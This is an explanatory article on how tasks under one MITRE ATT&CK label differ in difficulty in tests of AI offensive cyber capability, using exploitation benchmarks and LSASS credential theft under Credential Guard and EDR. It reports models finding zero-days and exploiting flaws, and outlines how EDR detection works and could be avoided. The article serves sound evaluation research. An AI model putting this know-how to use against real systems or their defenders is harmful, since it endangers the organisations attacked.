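# How Difficulty Varies Within One ATT&amp;CK Technique in Tests of AI Offensive Cyber Capability

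## What an ATT&amp;CK technique label records

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against computer systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started it in 2013 and updates it twice a year. Each method has a number, so when two security teams both write "T1003" in an incident report, they mean the same kind of act, even if the intruders used different tools. Evaluators of AI models use these numbers to label their tests of whether a model can carry out parts of a cyber attack.

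The work covered by one ATT&CK technique label can be easy or very hard. For example, T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, may apply both to an attacker who runs a published exploit (a ready-made program that takes advantage of a known software flaw) and to one who finds and exploits a flaw that nobody has reported. A model's score on T1190 therefore means little until the reader knows which of these the model had to do.

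### From tactic to procedure

ATT&CK describes an attack at four levels. The top level is the tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage of the attack. When an attacker steals passwords from a Windows computer, the tactic is Credential Access, which means getting the names and passwords of accounts. The second level is the technique, the method of achieving that aim. One technique for Credential Access is T1003, which MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) defines as taking login details, in readable or scrambled form, from the places where an operating system keeps them. The third level is the sub-technique, a more specific form of the method. For example, T1003.001, LSASS Memory, covers theft from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that checks logins.

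The lowest level is the procedure, a particular way of carrying out a technique or sub-technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, to insert code into the LSASS process and read credentials from its memory. One procedure can involve several techniques, and MITRE counts this one under PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. Procedures have no numbers of their own, but each technique's page lists examples used by named groups or pieces of malware. Practitioners disagree about where one procedure ends and the next begins.

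The first public version of ATT&CK, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month; mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate, smaller catalogues. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for version 19.1, which agrees with MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. The April release also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so anyone comparing results by tactic across 2026 needs to know which version each evaluator used.

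### A catalogue for defenders

ATT&CK came out of FMX, a research project on detecting intruders who had already got into a network. MITRE staff played attackers and defenders on a monitored part of the organisation's own network. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a 2018 design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (revised in 2020), gives the project's main measure of success: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer it, both sides needed a list of documented behaviours, and the list became ATT&CK.

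This purpose shaped what goes into an entry. Strom and colleagues list every field, including the technique's name and number, the tactics it serves, a description, the platforms it works on, the data that could reveal it, ways to detect and prevent it, and examples of its use. No field records difficulty. The closest are two fields for preconditions, which give the state the system must be in and the permissions the attacker must already hold. An attacker who meets these preconditions may still need ten minutes or several weeks to carry out the technique.

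The examples of use listed under a technique do not record how difficult each use was. MITRE's entry for LSASS Memory, *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), lists several groups that used Mimikatz, a free and widely known tool for extracting Windows credentials. It also lists APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, as using both public and custom tools. Writing a custom tool presumably takes more skill than downloading Mimikatz, but both are recorded under the same technique number. For a set of attacks in Poland in 2025, the entry records only that the intruders tried to steal credentials.

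Difficulty indirectly influences which techniques MITRE includes. Strom and colleagues say they rely on reported incidents partly to exclude theoretical techniques that are too hard or not useful enough for attackers to use often. A technique's inclusion is therefore some evidence that real attackers can carry out at least one form of it, but it does not indicate how hard the other forms are.

MITRE once tried to record difficulty in PRE-ATT&CK, a companion catalogue from 2017 that covered what attackers do before they enter a network, such as research and preparation. A copy of its data hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a yes-or-no field named "Difficulty for the Adversary" with a short explanation beside it. For example, the explanation in an entry about submitting code to mobile app stores refers to the registration fees for throwaway accounts. A single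 yes or no for a whole technique could not show how difficulty varied within it. MITRE retired PRE-ATT&CK in October 2020 and moved its subject matter into two new tactics in the main catalogue, according to that month's *Updates* (2020).

The rules for grouping behaviours matter even more here than the missing field. When MITRE's curators consider a new behaviour, they ask what it achieves, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders could detect or prevent it. They normally add it to an existing entry if neither the way attackers carry it out nor the way defenders counter it differs in concept from that entry. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website's database to run commands by typing them into an input that the site fails to check. There are many ways to do this, but the curators judged that defenders detect and prevent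 them in much the same way, so they placed SQL injection inside T1190 as a technical detail.

Grouping attacks by how they look to a defender is sensible for defence, since the same web logs can reveal a crude attack and an ingenious one. But it means that anyone measuring skill will find easy and hard attacks under the same technique number whenever they look alike to a defender. For example, T1190 applies to targets from websites and databases to network appliances, yet its current entry, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), has no sub-techniques.

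### The reform of 2020

In 2020, MITRE introduced sub-techniques to deal with one kind of unevenness among techniques, their widely differing scope. *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, by Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, describes how this problem affected Red Canary, a security company that had labelled more than 1,000 detection rules with ATT&CK's numbers. DLL Search Order Hijacking, which gets Windows to load the wrong program library, was a single narrow behaviour, while Process Injection, which runs code inside another program's process, was a broad family of behaviours. A company that could detect "one technique" might therefore have covered nearly everything under it or only a small part.

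MITRE's remedy was to introduce sub-techniques. Curators moved narrow entries under broader parents and divided broad entries into parts. The first full release with sub-techniques, in July 2020, cut the number of techniques from 266 to 156 and included 272 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2020). Strom and colleagues list several aims for the change, including bringing techniques to a similar level of generality and making clear that a technique can take many forms.

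Sub-techniques help an evaluator somewhat, because the label T1003.001 is more specific than T1003. But the curators divided techniques by behaviour and often by platform, so one sub-technique can still cover both using a public tool and writing a new one. Some techniques, such as T1190, had no natural division and have no sub-techniques.

Choosing the label also takes judgement. Donohue and colleagues call the mapping of behaviour to ATT&CK "an art, not a science". In a study by Das and colleagues, two cybersecurity researchers separately checked 147 technique labels assigned to attacker behaviour in 25 threat reports. Their agreement was 0.67 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. The team then changed or dropped 34 of the labels (23%). Written reports of real attacks are often vague, whereas the designer of a test knows what it is meant to exercise.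 Labels on AI tasks may well be more reliable for that reason, but two evaluators could still label the same task differently.

### How an AI cyber task works

A task is one test item, defined by its target, the information the model starts with, the tools it can use, and the criterion for success. The target is usually one or more simulated computers on an isolated network. The evaluator writes instructions and connects the model to software that runs its commands and returns the output. The model then issues commands and reads the results until it succeeds, gives up, or reaches a limit on time, steps, or cost.

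Scoring is often automatic. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a format that comes from security competitions, the evaluator hides a string of characters in the target, and the model succeeds if it submits the string. Other tasks check the state of the target afterwards, such as whether the model controls a particular account. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators commonly run a task several times and report the share of successes. A recovered string shows that the model reached the end of the task, but doesn't prove that it used the labeled technique, because a simulated system may contain a shortcut that its designer overlooked.

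Suppose a task gives the model control of an administrator's account on a Windows computer and requires it to submit the password of another logged-in user. The evaluator labels the task T1003.001. If the evaluator then installs security software that blocks the best-known tools, the label doesn't change, although the model may have to do quite different work.

Evaluators attach the labels to connect test results to real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that companies write out the steps of an attack in order, and it names ATT&CK as a framework for mapping the attacker's tactics and techniques. Companies can then look for the steps that hold attackers back and relate each threat to the capabilities they test. The labels help with this by showing which parts of an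 attack a set of tests touches and which it leaves out.

The same report also shows a limit of the labels. Most developers have set thresholds, levels of capability at which they will add safeguards, and according to the Frontier Model Forum nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's vendor) as a major marker. Several companies also single out attacks on well-protected targets. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, refers to a corporate network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. A technique number doesn't record whether the model discovered a zero-day or how well the target was protected, so a developer could have results for every technique in the catalogue and still not know whether its model had crossed one of these thresholds.

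### Difficulty and its three sources

Difficulty depends on the solver and the conditions of the test as well as the task. Let *p*(*t*, *s*, *c*) be the probability that solver *s* completes task *t* under conditions *c*, which include the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and any human help. Task A is harder than task B for a given solver under given conditions if its *p* is lower. The order may differ for another solver. A task that depends on the documentation of an obscure product might take a person a day of reading but a model very little time, if the documentation was in its training data. Changing the conditions can also reverse the order, for instance when a tight time limit rules out a slow but simple search.

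For a fixed solver and fixed conditions, tasks under one label differ in difficulty for three main reasons.

The information supplied is the easiest factor for an evaluator to change. The instructions for an exploitation task can name the flaw and include a working exploit, describe the flaw in a sentence, or give only the target's network address. The model has to find or work out anything the evaluator omits.

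Difficulty also depends on the target and its defences. A flaw in a small practice application is usually easier to find than the same type of flaw in a large commercial product. A computer may have no protection, or it may run software that detects and blocks suspicious behaviour. A test is also easier if detection doesn't count as failure, because a model can then pass even if it sets off every alarm.

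The required procedure is what the model has to do. One task needs a single run of a public tool, another needs changes to that tool, and a third needs a new program and many steps in the right order.

These sources of difficulty affect one another. If the model isn't given an exploit, it has to write one, and if a defence blocks the usual tool, it has to use another procedure. An evaluator can still vary them largely separately, for example by keeping the target fixed and giving fewer hints in each version of the task. If the success rate falls, the evaluator knows that the loss of hints caused it. The evaluator couldn't identify the cause by comparing two unrelated tasks with the same technique number.

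This is why the sentence "the model can perform technique X" is ambiguous. It may mean that the model completed at least one task under the label, perhaps the simplest, and perhaps only once in ten attempts. It may mean that the model completed most of the tasks in one test set, a result that depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks the evaluator chose. Or a reader may take it to mean that the model could carry out the technique in any form against any target, which no practical set of tests could establish. Two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model and technique, and both be right about the tasks they used.

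Defenders have long faced the same ambiguity when they say they "cover" a technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of a company that logs every use of one Windows command that displays network settings. An attacker can get the same details through PowerShell, so the company has covered one procedure, not the whole technique. Strom and colleagues advise anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures the claim includes, and the same advice applies to claims about what an AI model can do.

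## Exploiting a vulnerability: from a published exploit to an unknown flaw

T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, applies when an attacker uses a weakness in an internet-facing system to get into a network. MITRE counts software bugs, temporary glitches and misconfigurations as weaknesses.

Like T1190, two techniques used at other points in an attack cover both published exploits and unknown flaws. T1203, Exploitation for Client Execution, involves a flaw in a program on a user's computer, such as a web browser. T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, involves a flaw that lets an attacker with limited access to a computer gain more control over it.

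### What the starting information leaves to do

An attacker who starts with only a target has three jobs. The first is to find a flaw. The second is to trigger it by building an input that reaches the faulty code and makes it misbehave, often by crashing the program. A crash alone doesn't let the attacker in, so the third job is to turn the misbehaviour into reliable access, for example by making the program run the attacker's commands.

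The information supplied with a task removes some of this work:

| Starting information | Finding the flaw | Triggering it | Turning it into access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working public exploit | Done | Done | Mostly done, apart from fitting it to the target |
| Proof of concept | Done | Done | Still to do |
| Patch or detailed advisory | Narrowed to the changed or named code | Still to do | Still to do |
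| Short description | Narrowed to a component or type of flaw | Still to do | Still to do |
| Nothing | Still to do | Still to do | Still to do |

A proof of concept is an input or short program that demonstrates the flaw, often by crashing the target. A patch is the vendor's fix, and comparing the software before and after the patch shows where the flaw probably was. But developers sometimes bundle a fix with unrelated changes, so a patch may narrow the search to a few lines or to a few thousand.

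The amount of work in each job depends on the type of flaw. With SQL injection, the input that triggers the flaw may already return data from the database, so the last two jobs are nearly one job. With a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, an attacker may crash the program quickly and then spend days trying to control what it does.

Security companies have rated exploits along these lines for years. Tripwire, which sells software that scores the vulnerabilities on a company's network, bases its skill rating on the material available to an attacker. The rating is lowest when a worm or ready-made attack toolkit includes the exploit. It increases from exploit code that may not fully work, to a proof of concept, to a technical write-up without one. It is highest when no exploit is known. The scale is based on a practitioner's judgement, not measurement,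 but it implies that a single CVE's difficulty changes over time. A flaw that took expert work to exploit on the day of its disclosure may take almost no expertise once someone publishes a working exploit.

### How the target changes the work

Two tasks with the same starting information can still differ greatly in difficulty because of the target. One factor is the amount of code. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, with a median of 387,491 lines of code per task. Another factor is the length of the input needed to trigger the flaw. The two models compared on this, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did best where the known triggering input was under 10 bytes. Where it was over 100 bytes, as in 65.7% of the tasks, they succeeded only about 10% of the time. A long input often means that the program has to read a complicated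 file format before it reaches the faulty code, so the model must build a file valid enough to get that far.

Difficulty also depends on whether the model has the source code. Many customers receive only the compiled program, which lacks the original names and comments. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave models the compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix, with no source code or description. Its 100 tasks came from 53 projects. To pass the triggering test, a model had to produce an input that set off the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. To pass the exploitation test, it had to retrieve a secret from a server running the old version.

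OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks and exploited it in 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered it in 85% and exploited it in 6%. The two systems look almost equal at triggering flaws but far apart at exploiting them, so an evaluator who labelled both tests T1190 and reported only one would give a very different impression depending on which test they chose.

Protections built into the software mainly affect the last job. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what to write. A stack canary is a secret value placed in memory so that the program can detect certain kinds of overwriting and stop.

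*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this last job separately. Each of its 898 tasks gives the model the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and the model has to use these to run its own code on the target. With protections off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Both models failed most of the tasks even though someone else had already found and triggered the flaw. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

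They then reran the solved tasks with standard protections on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Part of the drop may be chance, since a model can fail a task it solved before even if nothing has changed, and rerunning only the solved tasks can't show new successes on the others. But both models lost over 70% of their solves, which is probably too much for chance to explain. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on standard protections in their compiled programs, Codex similarly exploited only 2 of the 20 targets it had solved before.

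ExploitGym also allows a rough comparison across the three techniques. Of its tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries. Another 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and an evaluator would probably label these T1203. The other 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and fit T1068. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks on ordinary programs and libraries, 21% of the V8 tasks and 6% of the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved fewer in the first two groups (14% and 15%) but more of the kernel tasks (11%). Wang and colleagues say that kernel flaws are harder because other processes keep changing the shared memory, many flaws depend on timing, and a crash leaves little information.

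Some targets also require an attacker to chain several flaws or steps. One flaw might reveal where something is in memory, another might let the attacker change it, and a third might be needed to escape a sandbox, a layer that isolates the program from the rest of the computer. Every step has to succeed, so a model with a 70% chance at each of three independent steps would complete the chain about 34% of the time. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that crashed only a developers' test version of V8, and worked through several stages until it could run code on the normal version. The same model failed when the researchers turned the protections back on.

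Targets may lack such defences. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application*, which reproduces text from the ATT&CK entry, describes attackers who choose network appliances because those devices don't support strong security software. An old appliance and a fully protected browser can both require a memory exploit, but the one for the appliance takes far less work.

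### Where ATT&CK puts exploit development

T1190 covers the use of an exploit, and ATT&CK puts the preparation under a separate tactic, Resource Development. T1587.004 (Develop Capabilities: Exploits) covers attackers who write their own exploits. T1588.005 (Obtain Capabilities: Exploits) covers those who download, buy or steal them, and T1588.006 (Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities) covers those who acquire information about flaws. Searching for an unknown flaw fits best under T1587.004, because the search is usually part of building the exploit.

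The split makes sense for defenders, because an attacker develops an exploit on their own computers and the victim can observe only its use. In a test of an AI model, though, the split can hide most of the work. Suppose a model spends three hours searching a program's code, finds an unknown flaw, writes an exploit and sends it to the target. T1190 describes only the sending, which takes a few seconds. If the evaluator applies no other label, a table of results by tactic would show a success under Initial Access and an empty row under Resource Development, where the model did nearly all of its work, including the hardest part.

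Evaluators can reduce the problem by labelling both stages. A task that supplies a working exploit needs only the T1190 label. A task that requires the model to find and download an exploit also needs T1588.005, and one that requires the model to write an exploit also needs T1587.004. These extra labels are still broad. T1587.004 covers both repairing a nearly finished exploit and discovering an unknown flaw in a browser, so evaluators also have to state what information the model starts with.

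### Experiments that change only the information

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, mostly in websites, with and without each flaw's CVE description. GPT-4 had a web browser, a command line and web search, and got five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once with the description and one (7%) without it.

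The 87% is a best-of-five figure. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time on average, so the exploits were much less reliable than an 87% success rate would mean. A model with web search that knows which CVE it faces can also look for more material about it, so the 87% may reflect more help than a short description alone.

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their data are less clear. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. The description must have helped with more than finding the flaw, perhaps by explaining how it worked. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4 would settle on one type of attack and keep trying variations of it when it should have moved on. With only 15 flaws and a model from 2023, the experiment is now mainly of historical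 interest, but later researchers have kept its basic design.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 40 web vulnerabilities, all rated critical, using three agent frameworks (software that helps a model plan and use tools). The model received the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting and no information about it in the zero-day setting. With five attempts, the best success rate was 25% with the description and 13% without it. Removing the description roughly halved the success rate here, but cut it by more than nine-tenths in the earlier experiment.

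The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues counted any of eight outcomes as a success, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected database table, and the model could use any flaw to achieve one. One framework, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. Its logs showed that it had found easier flaws than the ones described. In one payroll application, the CVE concerned an inner page, but AutoGPT got in through a similar flaw in the login form.

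Withholding information therefore doesn't always make a task harder. If a test accepts any way into the system, a description can direct the model to a difficult flaw when the system also has an easy one. The word "zero-day" can also suggest more skill than the model needed. Another framework in the study had access to sqlmap, a public tool that automatically finds and exploits SQL injection flaws. Database access, the attack sqlmap helps with most, made up 68% of that framework's successes in the zero-day setting.

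CyberGym has the most detailed set of information levels. At level 0, the model gets only the code of the vulnerable program. Level 1 adds a short description of the vulnerability. Level 2 adds the stack trace from a crash, which lists the functions that were running and their locations in the code. Level 3 adds the patch and the fixed code. At every level, the model must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find and trigger a flaw, but not whether it can use the flaw to gain access.

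GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0. At level 1 it solved 141 of 1,507, or 9.4%, and it did much better again at levels 2 and 3. The descriptions have a median of 24 words, but they can remove a lot of work. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the developers' notes on each patch, and removed tasks whose notes didn't give enough information, such as the approximate location and cause of the flaw. One description names the function that reads a particular image format and says that the flaw appears when one block of the file is too short. GPT-4.1 searched for the function, found a sample image in the project's test files and altered it until the program crashed. At level 0 it would have had to pick that function out of the whole program.

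Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues include level 3 because attackers study published patches to attack systems that haven't installed them. Both choices are reasonable, since level 1 resembles the situation of a developer with a bug report, and level 3 resembles the situation of an attacker after a fix is public.

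The content of hints matters as well as the amount. In the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), adding the type of vulnerability to the model's instructions helped less, and less consistently, than the previous level of hints did. Knowing which page has an injection flaw is more useful than knowing only that the website has one somewhere.

Patches seem to help even when a model can see only the compiled program. Wijayadi and colleagues tested Codex on 20 CyberBinGym tasks, with and without the patched version of the program. Codex exploited the flaw in two tasks without the patched version and in five with it. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, but the logs show plausible ways the patch helped. In some runs it led the model to the flaw, and in others it helped the model drop an unpromising idea and look elsewhere. CyberBinGym's patches are also less precise hints than those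 in CyberGym. The median fix changes 1,003 lines across about 30 files in CyberBinGym, compared with 7 lines in one file in CyberGym.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Models in 2026 find flaws without a description far more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 did. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to CyberGym's level 0. It covers 920 vulnerabilities and takes some of its data from CyberGym. The model receives the code without a description and has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix that doesn't break the program. GPT-5.4, with 90 minutes and $10 per task, caused a crash in 67.9% of the tasks. In 22.2% it went on to write a fix that also worked for the flaw the researchers had on record.

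The 22.2% is the better figure to compare with GPT-4.1's 3.5%, because each refers to one particular flaw. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks have different tasks and budgets. But the newer result is about six times as high, even though that test also requires a working fix, which should lower the score. Progress within the newer benchmark was also fast, as GPT-5.2-Codex had reached 6.5% on the first 615 tasks.

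The 67.9% overstates the danger because many crashes can't be turned into access, although it may seem more relevant to an attacker, who usually doesn't need one particular flaw. The budget also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 39.7% of the tasks under the $10 limit and in 66.3% without it, so a low score at finding flaws may be partly due to the evaluator stopping the model early.

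These results don't show whether the gap between working with and without a description has narrowed, because measuring it requires both scores for the same model under the same conditions. CyberGym-E2E's easier setting doesn't provide this comparison, since it gives the model the triggering input and only requires it to repair the program. Scores with a description have presumably risen too. ExploitGym, for example, refers to Claude Opus 4.6's strong performance at reproducing flaws in CyberGym.

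The answer could also depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 2.7 times as high with a description as without, a difference of 6 percentage points. If a newer model scored 60% with a description and 22% without, the ratio would be about the same, but the difference would be 38 points. The 2026 results do support the more limited claim that models now regularly find flaws nobody has described to them, so the 7% from 2024 is badly out of date.

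The 2024 conclusion that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it doesn't hold for every target either. In CyberBinGym, the best system recovered 88% of the flaws but exploited only 20%, though having the patched version as a guide made the flaws easier to find. The targets also differed. Fang and colleagues mostly tested websites, where triggering a flaw often comes close to giving the attacker access, while CyberBinGym consists of memory errors in compiled programs.

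### Solving an old flaw from memory

Most zero-day tests use old vulnerabilities. The evaluator removes the vulnerability's description from the instructions but can't remove it from the model's training data, which may include the CVE entry, the patch and a published exploit. If the model has memorized this material, it starts with a good deal of information, although the evaluator has recorded that it had none.

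Researchers usually check for this by comparing flaws disclosed before and after the end of the model's training data. In the CyberGym tests with descriptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%. In CyberGym-E2E, without descriptions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% and 18.8%, and GPT-5.2 solved 21.7% and 13.0%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and both teams concluded that memory had little effect.

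That conclusion is convincing for the Claude models but weaker for the GPT models, whose success rates were about 40% lower on the later flaws. With a description, GPT-4.1 solved only 8 of the 142 later tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Without a description (level 0), it solved 5 of them, or 3.5%. This matches its rate on the full set, so memory doesn't seem to explain those few successes. The description helped GPT-4.1 solve only 3 more of the later tasks, a much smaller gain than on the whole benchmark and possibly just chance.

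The check also stops working as benchmarks age. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym became public in April 2025. If a model's training data extend beyond that date, the benchmark has no flaws from after the training cutoff for comparison.

Old software causes a related problem, because it often contains other flaws that are already public. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured it in 210 and used the intended flaw in 120. Wang and colleagues say that models may already know about flaws in older versions, but in the logs they mostly saw models discover a more useful flaw close to the intended one. They used two other AI models to judge which flaw each run had exploited. On 58 runs that human experts also judged, one model agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. An evaluator who checks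 only for the secret can't tell whether the model remembered a flaw, discovered one or used the one supplied.

Private tasks are one way to reduce the problem. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the AI testing company Irregular, reports results on unpublished challenges designed to avoid overlap with public ones. The hardest group requires expert-level work to find flaws and develop exploits. Leading models scored near zero on it until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn that year. Memory of published solutions is unlikely to explain this rise. However, Irregular attributes it partly to better software around the models, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks to judge their difficulty.

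Flaws that were unknown when the model found them are the strongest evidence, because the model could not have learned of them from a public report. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran models on current versions of 431 open-source projects without describing any flaws. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. In 2026, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for building AI image workflows, during the tests for *AgentCyberRange*. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) reports two zero-days in V8. The researchers developed one into an exploit that could run code of their choice, and Chrome's reward programme awarded $20,000 for it.

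These discoveries show that models can find unknown flaws, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Zero-days also vary in difficulty. Google and outside researchers search V8 constantly, while a flaw in a neglected library may survive because nobody has looked. Nine zero-days that turned up by accident during the main CyberGym tests had existed for an average of at least 969 days.

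A model can also find a real zero-day with help. In SEC-bench Pro, the instructions named a type of vulnerability and the source files to review, so the model had much less of V8's code to search. An evaluator who reports a zero-day should therefore also report what information the model was given at the start.

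## Stealing credentials: an unprotected machine and a monitored one

Two credential-theft tasks can require the same action but differ greatly in difficulty because one computer has defences that the other lacks. The clearest example is T1003.001, the LSASS Memory sub-technique of OS Credential Dumping.

### What Windows keeps in memory

Windows keeps login information so that users don't have to retype a password for every shared folder or printer. MITRE's *LSASS Memory* explains that after a user logs on, the system generates credential material and stores it in the memory of the LSASS process. This material includes hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords, and tickets, which prove a user's identity for a limited time. An attacker can often use a stolen hash or ticket to log in to another computer without learning the password.

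The value of the theft depends on who has logged on. *The Detection Gap*, a guide for security staff, points out that LSASS holds credentials for every logged-on user. The attacker may gain control of many other machines if a network administrator has connected to the computer to fix a problem, but may gain nothing if the only logged-on user is the one whose account the attacker already controls. Task designers therefore have to make sure that LSASS holds a credential worth stealing.

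Windows normally stops an ordinary user's programs from reading the memory of a system process such as LSASS, but it lets an administrator do so. A model that starts with an ordinary account must first gain administrator rights, which ATT&CK treats as a separate tactic, Privilege Escalation. If the model fails to gain them, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability to steal credentials.

An attacker with administrator rights on an unprotected machine can steal credentials with a public tool, Mimikatz. Its author did the difficult part years ago by working out how Windows arranges and scrambles credentials in memory. The attacker only has to get the tool onto the computer, run it and pick out the useful credentials from its output. Guides to Mimikatz are so common that any large model's training data probably includes many of them. Capable criminals rely on the tool too; MITRE lists the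 ransomware group BlackByte among its users. Other procedures for reading LSASS memory exist (the security researcher Jared Atkinson identifies four), but an attacker on an unprotected machine has little reason to prefer one over another.

### What each defence adds

Credential Guard, a Windows feature, uses the processor's support for virtual machines to isolate some credentials in a protected area. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1003 OS Credential Dumping Mappings*, only privileged system software can read them there. An attacker with administrator rights might run a tool without any error and still not get the credentials that matter. They would then have to recognise that the result is useless and look for credentials elsewhere.

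Credential Guard doesn't protect against every form of credential dumping, and it needs suitable hardware. According to MITRE's entry, it is off by default in Windows 10, but Microsoft has changed the defaults in later versions. An evaluator who reports only that the target was "a standard Windows computer" therefore leaves out an important detail, which is whether Credential Guard was on.

Since version 8.1, Windows has been able to run LSASS as a protected process. The credentials stay in LSASS, but Windows stops ordinary programs from reading its memory, even when an administrator runs them. Administrator rights, the usual precondition for T1003.001, are then not enough, and the attacker needs deeper control over the operating system or another source of credentials.

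Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors what programs do. MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) describes one pattern defenders can look for, in which an unusual program requests full access to LSASS and then copies memory, creates a file or changes Windows settings. Some legitimate security tools also read LSASS memory, so EDR software has to check which program is requesting access as well as what it does.

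If the EDR only raises alerts, stealing the credentials is as easy as on an unprotected machine. The alert makes the task harder only if the attacker has to avoid it or if someone acts on it. To avoid it, the attacker needs some idea of what the EDR treats as suspicious, which the EDR doesn't normally reveal.

EDR that blocks suspected attacks makes the theft itself harder. The best-known tools are likely to fail, so the attacker has to work out why and find a procedure that the product allows. A missing permission, a protected process and an EDR block can all look like a simple error. A model that misreads the error may repeat the attempt or give up on a plan that needed only a small change. Each failed attempt may also raise an alert.

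When analysts respond, the attacker has limited time. They can disconnect the computer from the network or change the stolen passwords, so an attacker with the credentials may still lose the chance to use them. Some responders are now AI systems, which can act quickly. *PocketAgents* (2026) tested AI defenders against a simulated attack on a small network. In 13 of the 18 trials that the researchers could evaluate, the defender contained the attack at the first computer, and its first block came 26 to 76 seconds after it began work. The attack used a fixed control server, which probably made it easier to stop than one run by an attacker who could adapt. Even so, an attacking model that takes a minute to plan its next command could lose its access in that time.

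These defences have no fixed order of difficulty. Credential Guard may defeat a tool that an alert-only EDR would only record, and a blocking product may miss a procedure that a careful analyst would notice. One defence can also make another more effective. If LSASS runs as a protected process, an attacker may have to try several procedures, which gives the EDR more chances to detect the attempts.

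The information supplied to a model affects the difficulty of exploitation tasks more than that of credential theft. A description of a flaw can save the model from searching hundreds of thousands of lines of code, whereas telling it that Windows keeps credentials in LSASS probably helps very little. Defences also affect the difficulty of exploitation, as the ExploitGym reruns showed. But exploitation can be hard even on an undefended target, because the model still has to find the flaw, while stealing credentials from LSASS with administrator rights is easy unless the evaluator adds defences.

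### Credentials obtained, with or without an alert

Suppose an evaluator gives a model administrator rights on a computer with alert-only EDR and runs the task ten times. The model obtains the credentials in nine runs, and the EDR raises an alert in seven of those nine. The model scores 90% if success means obtaining the credentials, but 20% if it means obtaining them without an alert. Both scores have the same label, T1003.001.

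The stricter score is the product of two probabilities:

*P*(obtained and no alert) = *P*(obtained) × *P*(no alert, given obtained) = 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2.

Both factors are useful to report. A model that rarely obtains the credentials and one that always obtains them but always sets off an alert would both score near zero on the stricter test. But the second model would be much more dangerous to a company without EDR.

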